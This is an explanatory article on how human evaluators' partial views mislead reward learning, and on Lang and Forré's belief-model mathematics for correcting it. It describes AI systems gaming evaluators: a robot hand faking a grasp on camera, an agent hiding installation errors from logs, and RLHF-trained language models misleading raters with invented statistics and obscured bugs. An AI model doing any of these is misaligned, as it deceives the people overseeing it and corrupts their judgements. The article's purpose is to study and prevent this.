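# Modelling a human evaluator's beliefs with foundation-model representations in reward learning

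## Why ratings can mislead a reward learner

Reward learning from human feedback, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains an AI system towards goals that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. Human evaluators look at samples of the system's behaviour and rate them, or say which of two they prefer. An algorithm fits a numerical reward to those judgements, and the system then trains to maximise that reward. The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude have all used RLHF or something close to it. Its weak point is the evaluator, who can only judge what they believe the system did.

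OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early example in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball. Evaluators watching short video clips approved because this looked like a grasp. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This was a sensible fix for one case, but it required someone to know that the hand was holding nothing.

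### From comparisons to a reward

A trajectory ξ is the complete record of what the system did and what resulted. An observation o is what the evaluator sees, which may be the whole trajectory or only a video clip or a log file. The return G(ξ) is a number for how good the trajectory is by the evaluator's values. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions, and the goal of training is to find a policy whose trajectories have a high average return.

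Few people could state G as a number, so the usual method asks them for comparisons. The standard assumption about how they choose, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the probability of preferring ξ to ξ′ to the gap between the two returns:

P(ξ preferred to ξ′) = σ(β · (G(ξ) − G(ξ′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The positive constant β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better option. With β = 1, the evaluator picks either of two equally good trajectories with equal probability, picks the better one 88% of the time when their returns differ by 2, and picks it more than 99% of the time when they differ by 5. We can also use the formula to infer returns from choices. If an evaluator with β = 1 picks ξ over ξ′ in 88% of many comparisons, the return of ξ must be about 2 higher than that of ξ′. Enough comparisons therefore determine every trajectory's return up to a single constant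 added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

In practice a neural network, the reward model, stands in for G. Training adjusts it until its implied choice probabilities match the choices people made, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to raise the modelled reward. In the 2017 work these steps ran in a loop, and the evaluator was asked to compare new pairs of clips on which the reward model was least certain. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one evaluator's time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the technical paper behind the announcement, needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With language models the items are usually two responses to the same prompt, and the judge may be a person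 or another language model. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reviews this practice in passing and notes that judges prefer longer responses, so responses grow longer as a side effect, and length accounts for much of the measured improvement.

All of this assumes that the evaluator's choice depends on G(ξ), the value of what happened. The evaluator of the robot hand had only a video and a belief about what it showed, with no access to G(ξ).

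### One rating, two lessons

Suppose a hand hovers in front of a ball, which looks like grasping on video, and the evaluator gives a thumbs-up. A learner that attributes the rating to what the hand did will conclude that hovering is valuable, whereas one that accounts for the evaluator's belief that the hand was grasping the ball will conclude that grasping is valuable. Lang and Forré (2025) use this case to motivate their proposal in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The difference is large in practice because the first learner scores hovering and grasping alike, so the policy settles on whichever is easier. The second learner can withhold the reward from hovering if it has some way to tell the two apart.

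An evaluator can also mistake a real grasp for a miss and give it a low rating. A learner that treats this rating as a judgment of what the hand actually did will train the hand not to grasp.

### What standard training converges to

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out where RLHF leads when evaluators see only part of what happens. They describe the evaluator's belief as a probability distribution over trajectories. On seeing o, the evaluator assigns each trajectory ξ a probability B(ξ | o) of being the one that produced it, and then judges o by the average return under that belief:

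G_O(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) · G(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ

The evaluator's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the perceived return, G_O, in place of G. A learner that assumes the evaluator sees everything inverts the formula and recovers G_O, but treats it as G. (The derivation assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observation.) The policy is then trained to maximize how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator. Training the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, has the same result.

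If the evaluator knew exactly which policy was acting and reasoned perfectly about its likely behaviour, the average perceived return would equal the average true return, whatever the observations left out. These conditions are unrealistic, and ratings mislead when the evaluator's beliefs do not keep up with what the policy has learned to do.

Lang and colleagues separate two kinds of error. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which its perceived return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the same quantity in the opposite direction. From these they define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

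- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its average perceived return is higher too. The definition makes no mention of intent.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its average true return is lower too. The evaluator is better informed, but the information costs more than it is worth. Their illustration is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

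The central theorem compares a policy that maximises the true return with one that maximises the return the evaluator perceives, in the case where neither is optimal by the other standard. The second policy, which RLHF favours, must show at least one of two failures relative to the first: more overestimation of its return or less underestimation. The proof starts from the fact that average perceived return minus average true return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the perceived return and lowers the true one, so the difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall.

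In one example, an agent sets up a computer. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1. The agent may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, which is worth another 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. It can also add an instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −6. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure.

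Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator considers the two readings of a silent log equally likely. An honest attempt is worth 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails, for an average of 3.5. An attempt with hidden errors is worth 11 or −5, for an average of 3.0. But the evaluator values the silent log at −2, halfway between 1 (the agent stopped) and −5 (it hid a failure), so the attempt with hidden errors appears to be worth 4.5 and RLHF selects it. With these values, RLHF selects honest logging only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

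An evaluator who is too suspicious can also mislead a reward learner. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best course is then to install the drivers and stop, but this leaves a silent log, which looks terrible to the evaluator. RLHF instead selects an open attempt at the installation, which will probably fail. The table gives the averages calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas.

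| What the agent does | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Perceived return (same case) | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Perceived return (same case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs drivers and stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Also tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Also tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The researchers also simulated such examples, using a synthetic evaluator whose beliefs they set. As predicted, standard reward learning chose to hide errors in the first case and to make the doomed open attempt in the second. They then gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs and let it account for them. In three of four settings, two with CUDA and two with a similar task, this produced the truly best policy where the standard method had failed, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. The method still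 failed in the fifty-fifty CUDA case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so no number of ratings can separate the values of those two outcomes. The experiments used worlds with a handful of states and a fully known evaluator, so they confirm the mathematics but give little idea of how often real training goes wrong in this way.

### Evidence from human evaluators

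Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in people. They used RLHF to train two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short Python programs. For question answering, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model trained on human evaluations of such arguments, and a general one trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human evaluations, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward after a pilot study in which people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

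The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, whom the researchers hired through Upwork, and 10 engineering and computer science students. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes per answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes per program, which they could run and test.

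| Setting | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not slacking. The trained model's arguments contained invented statistics and were more consistent in defending wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The errors were not hidden from view as the ball was, and the evaluators could have found them with more time, but still came away with false beliefs about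 whether the output was correct.

How far this reflects ordinary RLHF is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that bugs may explain a significant part of the findings. The training code cut the passages short, and a check with GPT-4o indicated that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The policy could therefore seldom answer correctly, and the reward could not depend on whether its answer was correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They re-ran only the question-answering setting with the general reward, and they did not repeat the human study. They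 also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The original authors replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They argued that truncation is common outside the richest laboratories, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to check a long source. The reply has some force, but the paper had presented its setup as standard practice and had mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld passage. The error rates in the table are still good evidence that people accept such outputs, but weak evidence that a well-run training process would produce them. The experiment does show what a policy learns when its judge cannot check the facts, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analysed.

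Later work has found other ways that beliefs can affect ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies evaluators' beliefs about what the agent can do. For example, an evaluator who thinks a robot is clumsy might prefer that it take a longer route, even if it could manage the shortcut. Priming people with information about the agent changed both their beliefs and their preferences. In theory and in simulation, a mismatch between these beliefs and the agent's actual abilities led to worse policies. The researchers have not yet tested this in a full training run on human labels.

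Some ratings may not reflect a settled judgement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate test, Wu corrupted half of a reward model's preference data. Picking the outputs that this model scored highest was no better than picking at random, although its scores kept rising. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's ratings of identical content ran across the entire scale. Knowing what the evaluator believed would not correct such ratings, because it helps only when the evaluator has a stable view of how good the believed behaviour would be.

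### Crediting the rating to the belief

Where evaluators do have such a view, an obvious remedy is to work out what they believed and attach the rating to that. Lang and colleagues did so in their toy examples, but their version needs a probability for every possible trajectory. Nobody thinks about a long computer session that way or could write all the probabilities down. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a list of how strongly the evaluator thinks each feature is present. Features are properties of behaviour that the evaluator cares about, such as "the hand is holding the ball" or "the program contains a security flaw".

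The list is still hard to get, because evaluators cannot list everything they care about. Lang and Forré look for a substitute inside pretrained models, which are large neural networks trained on a lot of text, images or other data before they are adapted to a task. When such a model processes an input, it computes many numbers, called internal activations, which make up its representation of the input. A linear probe reads a representation by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Training sets the weights so that the sum tracks some quantity, such as whether a statement is true.

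A probing method that works very well on one model can fail without warning on another. One such method had identified the bad programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. When Wen and colleagues applied a strengthened version to their own RLHF-trained models, it did little better than guessing. This result may not carry over to more capable models, because a small model that cannot solve a task may have no internal record of whether its answer is right. Still, it shows that a probe's readings can't be trusted without checking.

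Lang and Forré propose using a pretrained model twice, though they present the idea as preliminary and did not test it. A capable model receives the full trajectory and represents what happened. An adapted version receives only the observation and is meant to represent what the evaluator believed was happening. The method fits a reward function to the ratings using the second representation, because the evaluator rated what they believed happened, and then applies that function to the first. If this works for the robot hand, the function rewards grasping the ball and gives no reward for hovering in front of it.

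## Inferring values from ratings when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Lang and Forré start with the unrealistic case in which the reward learner knows exactly what the evaluator believed when giving each rating, because this case sets a limit on what their method can achieve. If the learner could not infer the evaluator's values from the ratings even then, there would be little point in imitating the beliefs with a pretrained model.

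### Two returns and one set of weights

The theory starts with a finite list of features. The ontology λ assigns each trajectory ξ a list of numbers, λ(ξ), giving the true strength of each feature. The reward weights R form a list of the same length and give the value that the evaluator places on one unit of each feature. The true return is

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

where the angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The evaluator has no access to λ(ξ). On seeing an observation o, they form the feature beliefs ε(o), a list of the strengths they think the features have. The perceived return is

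G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

Inference is possible because the same R appears in both formulas. The learner infers R from the ratings, which express G_O, and then combines R with λ to get G.

The last part of the belief model is V, the set of lists of weights that the learner considers possible. V may contain every list of weights, or prior knowledge may narrow it, but it must be a vector subspace, which means that adding two members of V, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another member. The belief model consists of the features, λ, ε and V, and excludes R because R is the unknown.

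Lang and Forré illustrate the theory with a code reviewer who cares about four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. The reviewer reads five programs, missing a vulnerability in program o5 but judging the other four correctly. Some of these programs are valid despite their syntax errors, which is odd for real code but doesn't affect the example. The paper gives no weights for the features, so suppose that they are, in the same order, −5, −2, 1 and 3.

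| Program | Believed features ε | True features λ | Rating G_O | True return G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −2 | −2 |
| o2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| o4 | (0, 3, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| o5 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | −2 |

### Why features replace probabilities over trajectories

Lang and colleagues' earlier model required a probability for every possible trajectory. An agent that chooses among ten commands twenty times has 10^20 possible command sequences. A reviewer is more likely to think "this looks valid and I see no security problem", which a short list of feature strengths can express.

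Features also suit a kind of mistake that the earlier model handles awkwardly. The reviewer of o5 can see the whole program and knows which program it is, but is wrong about one of its properties. Lang and Forré mention that an evaluator may read every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct.

The new model contains the old one as a special case, in which the features are all the possible steps, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. A feature's true strength is the number of times its step occurs in the trajectory, with later occurrences counting for less if the return discounts the future. Its believed strength is the average of that number under the evaluator's probabilities. R is then an ordinary reward function that gives each step a value. In the general theory, a feature can also describe the whole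 trajectory, so the return need not be a sum over steps.

### Solving for the weights

A learner that knows the reviewer's beliefs has five equations for four unknowns. The reviewer believed that o5 was valid and had none of the other features, so o5's rating of 3 is the weight of validity. Subtracting 3 from the ratings of o1, o2 and o3 gives the other three weights, which are −5, −2 and 1. The rating of o4 provides a check, and 3 × (−2) + 2 × 3 does equal its rating of 0.

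A learner that ignores beliefs and uses the true features cannot fit all the ratings, because programs o1 and o5 have identical true features but ratings of −2 and 3. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, predicts 0.5 for each. The other three programs fix the weight of validity at 3, so the weight of a vulnerability comes out at −2.5, half the correct penalty. A coding agent might find a shortcut that adds 3 units of simplicity and one vulnerability. The shortcut is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to the reviewer, but its value under the learned weights is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so training would encourage it. A belief model that wrongly represented the reviewer as having noticed the flaw in o5 would lead to the same −2.5, which is an instance of leakage.

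If o1 is removed, the reviewer believes that none of the remaining programs contains a vulnerability. The believed strength of that feature is then zero throughout, so any weight for it fits the ratings. The learner that uses true features instead infers a weight of 0 for a vulnerability, because o5 is rated 3 and validity accounts for the whole rating. This learner's weights fit all four ratings perfectly, so the developer has no sign that they are wrong. With the equations based on beliefs, the developer can see that the weight is undetermined and that finding it requires a program whose flaw the reviewer will notice.

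### What the ratings leave open

Lang and Forré call the general form of this gap the ambiguity and define it using two linear maps. Λ maps a set of weights to the true return of every trajectory, while E maps the same weights to the perceived return of every observation. In the example, E is the table's column of believed features, read as a matrix with one row per program. Λ has a row for every possible program, including those the reviewer hasn't seen.

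Let R be the reviewer's actual weights, and let R̃ be any other weights in V that explain the ratings equally well, so that E(R̃) = E(R) = G_O. The ambiguity follows in a few steps:

1. Let R′ = R̃ − R. Because E is linear, E(R′) = G_O − G_O = 0. The set of all weights that E sends to zero is the kernel of E, or ker E, so R′ lies in ker E.
2. R′ also lies in V, because V is a subspace that contains both R̃ and R.
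3. The return functions that belong to R̃ and R differ by Λ(R̃) − Λ(R) = Λ(R′).
4. In the other direction, adding any member of both ker E and V to R gives weights in V that explain the ratings just as well.

The possible differences between the inferred return function and the true one are therefore exactly

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

When o1 is missing and V contains all weights, ker E consists of the lists (t, 0, 0, 0) for any number t, so the ambiguity consists of the functions that add t for each unit of vulnerability in a program. With t = 5, the learner is indifferent to vulnerabilities. With t = 8, their weight becomes +3, and a policy trained on the result would learn to insert them. More ratings of the same four programs would not reduce the ambiguity. The fifty-fifty CUDA case had the same problem. According to Lang and colleagues, the ambiguity can make the regret, which is how far a policy's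 return falls short of the best possible, arbitrarily high.

The formula contains neither the ratings nor R, so a developer who knew the beliefs could compute the ambiguity before collecting any ratings and choose observations that reduce it.

Prior knowledge about values can also reduce the ambiguity by shrinking V. If V were restricted to values that count a vulnerability two and a half times as much as a syntax error, the weight of −2 for syntax errors would imply a weight of −5 for vulnerabilities, even without o1. In Lang and Forré's example, a writer of children's stories knows that a child likes scary stories exactly as much as the child dislikes moral lessons. Developers will rarely know such exact ratios. They are more likely to know that vulnerabilities are bad, but "the weight is negative" does not define a subspace, so V cannot express it. Knowing the sign would also not determine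 whether the weight is −0.1 or −50.

### When the ambiguity disappears

A belief model is complete when its ambiguity is zero, meaning that any change of weights within V that preserves every perceived return also preserves every true return. The learner may still not know the weights. For example, if no program in the environment could contain a vulnerability, the learner might never find out the weight of that feature, but the weight would not affect any true return.

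A sufficient condition for completeness is that every λ(ξ) lies in the span of the beliefs. This means that one can build the true features of any trajectory by multiplying the believed features of various observations by constants and adding them up:

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) · ε(o), summed over the observations o

The constants Z(ξ, o) may be negative. Multiplying both sides by the weights turns this into a formula for the true return:

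G(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) · G_O(o)

So if the condition holds, the true return of every trajectory is a fixed combination of ratings. If V contains all possible weights, the condition is also necessary.

The reviewer's beliefs about all five programs span every list of four numbers. A new program with a vulnerability, a syntax error and validity, but no simplicity, has features (1, 1, 0, 1). These features equal ε(o1) + ε(o2) − ε(o5), so the program's return is −2 + 1 − 3 = −4, although nobody has rated it. The weights also give −5 − 2 + 3 = −4. The true features of o5 equal ε(o1), so the true return of o5 is the rating of o1, −2.

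The condition does not require the beliefs to be correct. The reviewer has to believe that there is a vulnerability somewhere, but there need not be one. If the reviewer mistakenly believed that o1 had a flaw, its rating of −2 would be just as informative about how they feel about flaws. The beliefs can even describe something impossible. Lang and Forré define a further property, faithfulness, which holds, for instance, when each ε(o) is a combination of true feature lists, but they do not require it because people are not always that rational.

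If the evaluator never recognises a flaw in any observation, the ratings contain no information about how much the evaluator minds it. Some flaws in the work of very capable systems may go unrecognised in this way. One possible solution is to choose observations that make the type of flaw easy to recognise. Lang and Forré allow observations to include simulations that probe the evaluator's opinion of particular situations, so a developer could show the evaluator a program with an obvious vulnerability. This only works if the developer knows about that type of flaw and can make an example that the evaluator understands.

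### Whether real ratings fit the formulas

Lang and Forré suggest that future work could relax linearity, the assumption that the return is a weighted sum of features. This assumption can always be satisfied by a trivial belief model with a single feature, "goodness", whose true strength is G(ξ) and whose believed strength is G_O(o). But anyone who knew this model would already know the return function and have nothing left to infer. The approach is useful only if the belief model is easier to know than the return. That requires a list of meaningful features, and the assumption that the return is linear in those features could be false.

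Suppose the code reviewer cares whether a program has syntax errors but not how many, so any number of them lowers the rating by 2. The reviewer then rates o4 at 4 instead of 0, and the other ratings stay the same. A linear learner given the reviewer's beliefs and only the ratings of o1 to o4 infers weights of −1 for vulnerability, 2 for syntax error, 5 for simplicity and −1 for validity. These weights fit the four ratings exactly, yet they reward syntax errors and penalise valid code. Adding o5 exposes the problem, because the weights predict a rating of −1 and the reviewer gives it 3. Least squares on all five ratings gives weights of about −4.6, −0.5, 1.4 and 2.6, in the same order. The signs are right again, although the penalty for syntax errors is far too small. It is therefore worth collecting more observations than there are features, because the extra ones can reveal that the model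 is wrong.

A better list of features can fix some of these failures. The developer could replace the strength of "syntax error" with "has any syntax error" or, if the reviewer does not care about flaws in code that cannot run, add a feature for vulnerabilities in code that runs. Each added feature brings another unknown weight, and the learner must also know what the reviewer believes about that feature, which the reviewer's beliefs about the old features may not determine. For example, a reviewer who thinks a program is equally likely to be vulnerable or safe, and equally likely to run or fail, could give "vulnerable and runs" any probability from 0 to 50%.

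The formulas also assume that the evaluator can report G_O(o) as an exact number. Lang and Forré make this assumption to keep the theory simple, and acknowledge that people may lack full access to their own weights. Completeness guarantees a correct answer from exact ratings, but small rating errors can still change the answer a lot. If the reviewer rates o2 at 2 instead of 1, the ratings of o1 to o4 yield weights of −8, −4, −2 and 6, which wrongly makes simplicity a fault. With o5 included, least squares gives about −5.3, −2.1, 0.7 and 3.3, which is much closer to the truth. The rating of o5 helps because the reviewer believed o5 to be valid and nothing else, even though this belief was false. Real ratings can be much noisier than this, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found for identical content. Lang and Forré leave open how many ratings a learner would need for a given accuracy.

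In practice evaluators usually compare two items, which reveals G_O only up to an unknown constant. Adding a constant to every true return would be harmless, but a constant added to G_O may not stay constant when the learner converts G_O into true returns. For o1 to o4, the weights (−7, −4, −1, 7) raise all four perceived returns by 2, so they predict the same comparisons as the correct weights, even though they count simplicity against a program. Comparing o5 with any of the other programs would rule these weights out. Lang and Forré prove that the constant does no harm if the believed strengths add up to the same total for every observation, the true strengths add up to the same total for every trajectory, and V allows all features to have equal weight. This guarantee does not cover the example, because the reviewer's believed strengths add up to 1 for o5 and 5 for o4, but comparisons among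 the five programs are still enough to infer the reviewer's values.

Learning from comparisons also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues say its assumptions about people are false, but they defend it as an optimistic simplification and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their analysis.

Random errors tend to average out over many ratings, but consistent ones do not. Suppose a reviewer always rates longer programs higher. The reviewer may value length, or may have a bias towards it that they would like the learner to ignore, and the ratings are the same in both cases.

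### Why the ratings cannot supply the beliefs

A learner cannot identify the weights by fitting them and the beliefs to the ratings at the same time. Any weights fit any ratings, unless all the weights are zero, because the learner can pick beliefs for each observation that produce the required number. In the code example, the five ratings also fit a reviewer who values vulnerabilities at +1 and shares the other three weights. This reviewer, too, missed the flaw in o5. They noticed the flaw in o1 but believed that the program also had syntax errors of strength 3, so they rated it at 1 − 6 + 3 = −2.

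Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result for people's actions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the learner knows the policy and the environment completely, so further observation cannot help. Every reward function is still possible, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

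Such a planner seems contrived, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd explanations are hardly more complex than that:

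- The person values nothing and simply follows the policy.
- The person values doing whatever the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the greatest immediate reward.
- The person dislikes doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the least immediate reward.

Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also adds very little to the length of the program, so the correct explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. For ratings, the counterpart is a reviewer whose weights and beliefs are all reversed, which leaves each product of weight and belief unchanged.

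The argument has some weaknesses. It depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation takes up a single character. It also relies on a conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support this by pointing to the intricacy of human biases, which a full account of human planning would have to include. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, apparently with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. But the sign reversal does not rely on this conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself, because a learner that chose the wrong sign would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

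Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, and that it cannot get these from behaviour alone. They add that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions.

Earlier work had shown how much a learner can infer once it has such assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled agents who walk through a small grid to find somewhere to eat. The agents may have false beliefs about the restaurants and may give in to temptations they had planned to resist. The model starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs and biases, and raises the probability of the combinations that make the observed route likely. In one case, an agent takes a roundabout route while the noodle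 shop is closed. If the agent firmly believed that the shop was open, the route suggests that it likes noodles. If it did not believe this, the route is no evidence about noodles, just as the ratings are no evidence about vulnerabilities when the reviewer never believes that there is one.

Evans and colleagues also show what can happen when a learner treats systematic mistakes as random noise. In their example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, while their model, which includes temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. In an experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café on other occasions also favoured explanations based on temptation. This is evidence that people share the model's assumptions in simple everyday scenes. The experiment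 couldn't test whether their judgements were correct, because the agents were imaginary and had no true preferences to check against.

Other work makes different assumptions about beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) concerns beliefs about dynamics, meaning how the world responds to one's actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring an agent's goal and beliefs together from its actions, but assumes that the agent knows the true state of its environment. This leaves only the goal and the state to infer, and the program can list every combination of goal and starting state and multiply each one's weight by the probability of each observed action. If an evaluator has overlooked a flaw, assuming that they know the true state would rule out the mistake that the learner needs to account for.

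Lang and Forré assume the belief model is given before the learner uses any ratings, so they avoid the impossibility result but still have to say where the model comes from. Asking reviewers to list the flaws they noticed would help if they reported their beliefs honestly and completely. But nobody has a full list of the features that evaluators care about, so nobody can specify an exact belief model. Lang and Forré therefore look for an approximate model that covers the exact one, meaning that it can reproduce the exact model's pairs of true and perceived returns.

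## When an approximate model of the evaluator is good enough

A developer who cannot list the evaluator's features can still build a belief model from other features, such as the numbers in a pretrained model's representation. This section calls such a model a stand-in. Its ontology λ̂ describes trajectories in its own features. Its feature beliefs ε̂ use the same features to describe what the evaluator takes an observation to show. It also has a set V̂ of possible weights. The hats distinguish these from the evaluator's actual λ, ε and V, which nobody knows exactly. Lang and Forré work out what the stand-in must have in common with the evaluator's actual model for a learner to infer the right return from the stand-in.

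### Covering

Let Λ̂ and Ê turn stand-in weights into true and perceived returns, as Λ and E do for the evaluator's weights. The stand-in covers the evaluator's model if for every v in V there is a v̂ in V̂ with

Λ̂(v̂) = Λ(v) and Ê(v̂) = E(v)

The same v̂ must satisfy both equations. So for each set of values the evaluator might have, some set of stand-in weights gives every trajectory the right return and every observation the right rating.

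In the code review example, the reviewer's weights are −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. Suppose the stand-in has no feature for vulnerabilities in general, but has one for unsafe handling of user input and one for memory errors, which the reviewer dislikes equally. The stand-in weights (−5, −5, −2, 1, 3) then give the same returns as the reviewer's four weights, provided that the simulated beliefs leave out the flaw that the reviewer missed in program o5. The stand-in weights (a, a, b, c, d) would match any other reviewer weights (a, b, c, d) in the same way, so the stand-in covers the reviewer's model.

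Lang and Forré's main theorem on covering concerns a stand-in that covers the evaluator's model and is also complete, meaning that it has no ambiguity of its own. Any weights in V̂ that reproduce the ratings then yield the true return. The proof is short:

1. The evaluator's weights R lie in V, so by covering there are weights R̂ in V̂ with Λ̂(R̂) = G and Ê(R̂) = G_O.
2. The learner finds some weights R̃ in V̂ that fit the ratings, so Ê(R̃) = G_O. These may differ from R̂, but Ê sends the difference R̃ − R̂ to zero.
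3. Because the stand-in is complete, Λ̂ also sends that difference to zero. Therefore Λ̂(R̃) = Λ̂(R̂) = G.

If the feedback consists of comparisons, the same result holds up to a harmless constant, as long as both models meet the earlier condition on equal totals.

A stand-in that covers the evaluator's model has all of that model's ambiguity and possibly more, because any change to the evaluator's weights that leaves the ratings the same has a counterpart in the stand-in. The stand-in therefore cannot make up for missing information. If the reviewer never recognises a vulnerability, the reviewer's model is incomplete, and so is every stand-in that covers it.

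The code example shows how extra ambiguity arises. Suppose the reviewer recognises only the flaw in o1, which concerns user input. The ratings fix the weight of the user-input feature at −5 but leave the weight of memory errors open. The reviewer's own model is complete with the same ratings, because it treats both flaws as one feature. The developer could remove the ambiguity by showing the reviewer a program with an obvious memory error, or by restricting V̂ to weights that treat the two flaws alike.

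### Translating the stand-in's features

The definition of covering refers to features that nobody can list, so a developer cannot check it directly. Lang and Forré give a sufficient condition that is easier to investigate. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the stand-in's description of every trajectory into the evaluator's:

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ)

It is belief-compatible if it does the same for the beliefs about every observation:

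Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o)

In the code example, Ψ adds the strengths of the two kinds of flaw and copies the other three features.

To see why these conditions suffice, let Ψᵀ be the transpose of Ψ, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. For any list x, ⟨Ψx, R⟩ = ⟨x, ΨᵀR⟩. Hence

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ = ⟨Ψλ̂(ξ), R⟩ = ⟨λ̂(ξ), ΨᵀR⟩

G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩ = ⟨Ψε̂(o), R⟩ = ⟨ε̂(o), ΨᵀR⟩

For every R in V, the stand-in weights ΨᵀR reproduce both returns, so the stand-in covers the evaluator's model as long as V̂ contains these weights. Ψ translates the stand-in's features into the evaluator's, while Ψᵀ translates weights in the other direction, from the evaluator's to the stand-in's. Lang and Forré define a morphism of belief models as a linear map of weights that preserves both returns, and they prove that covering holds exactly when a morphism exists. If V contains all lists of weights, covering also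 implies that a belief-compatible translation exists.

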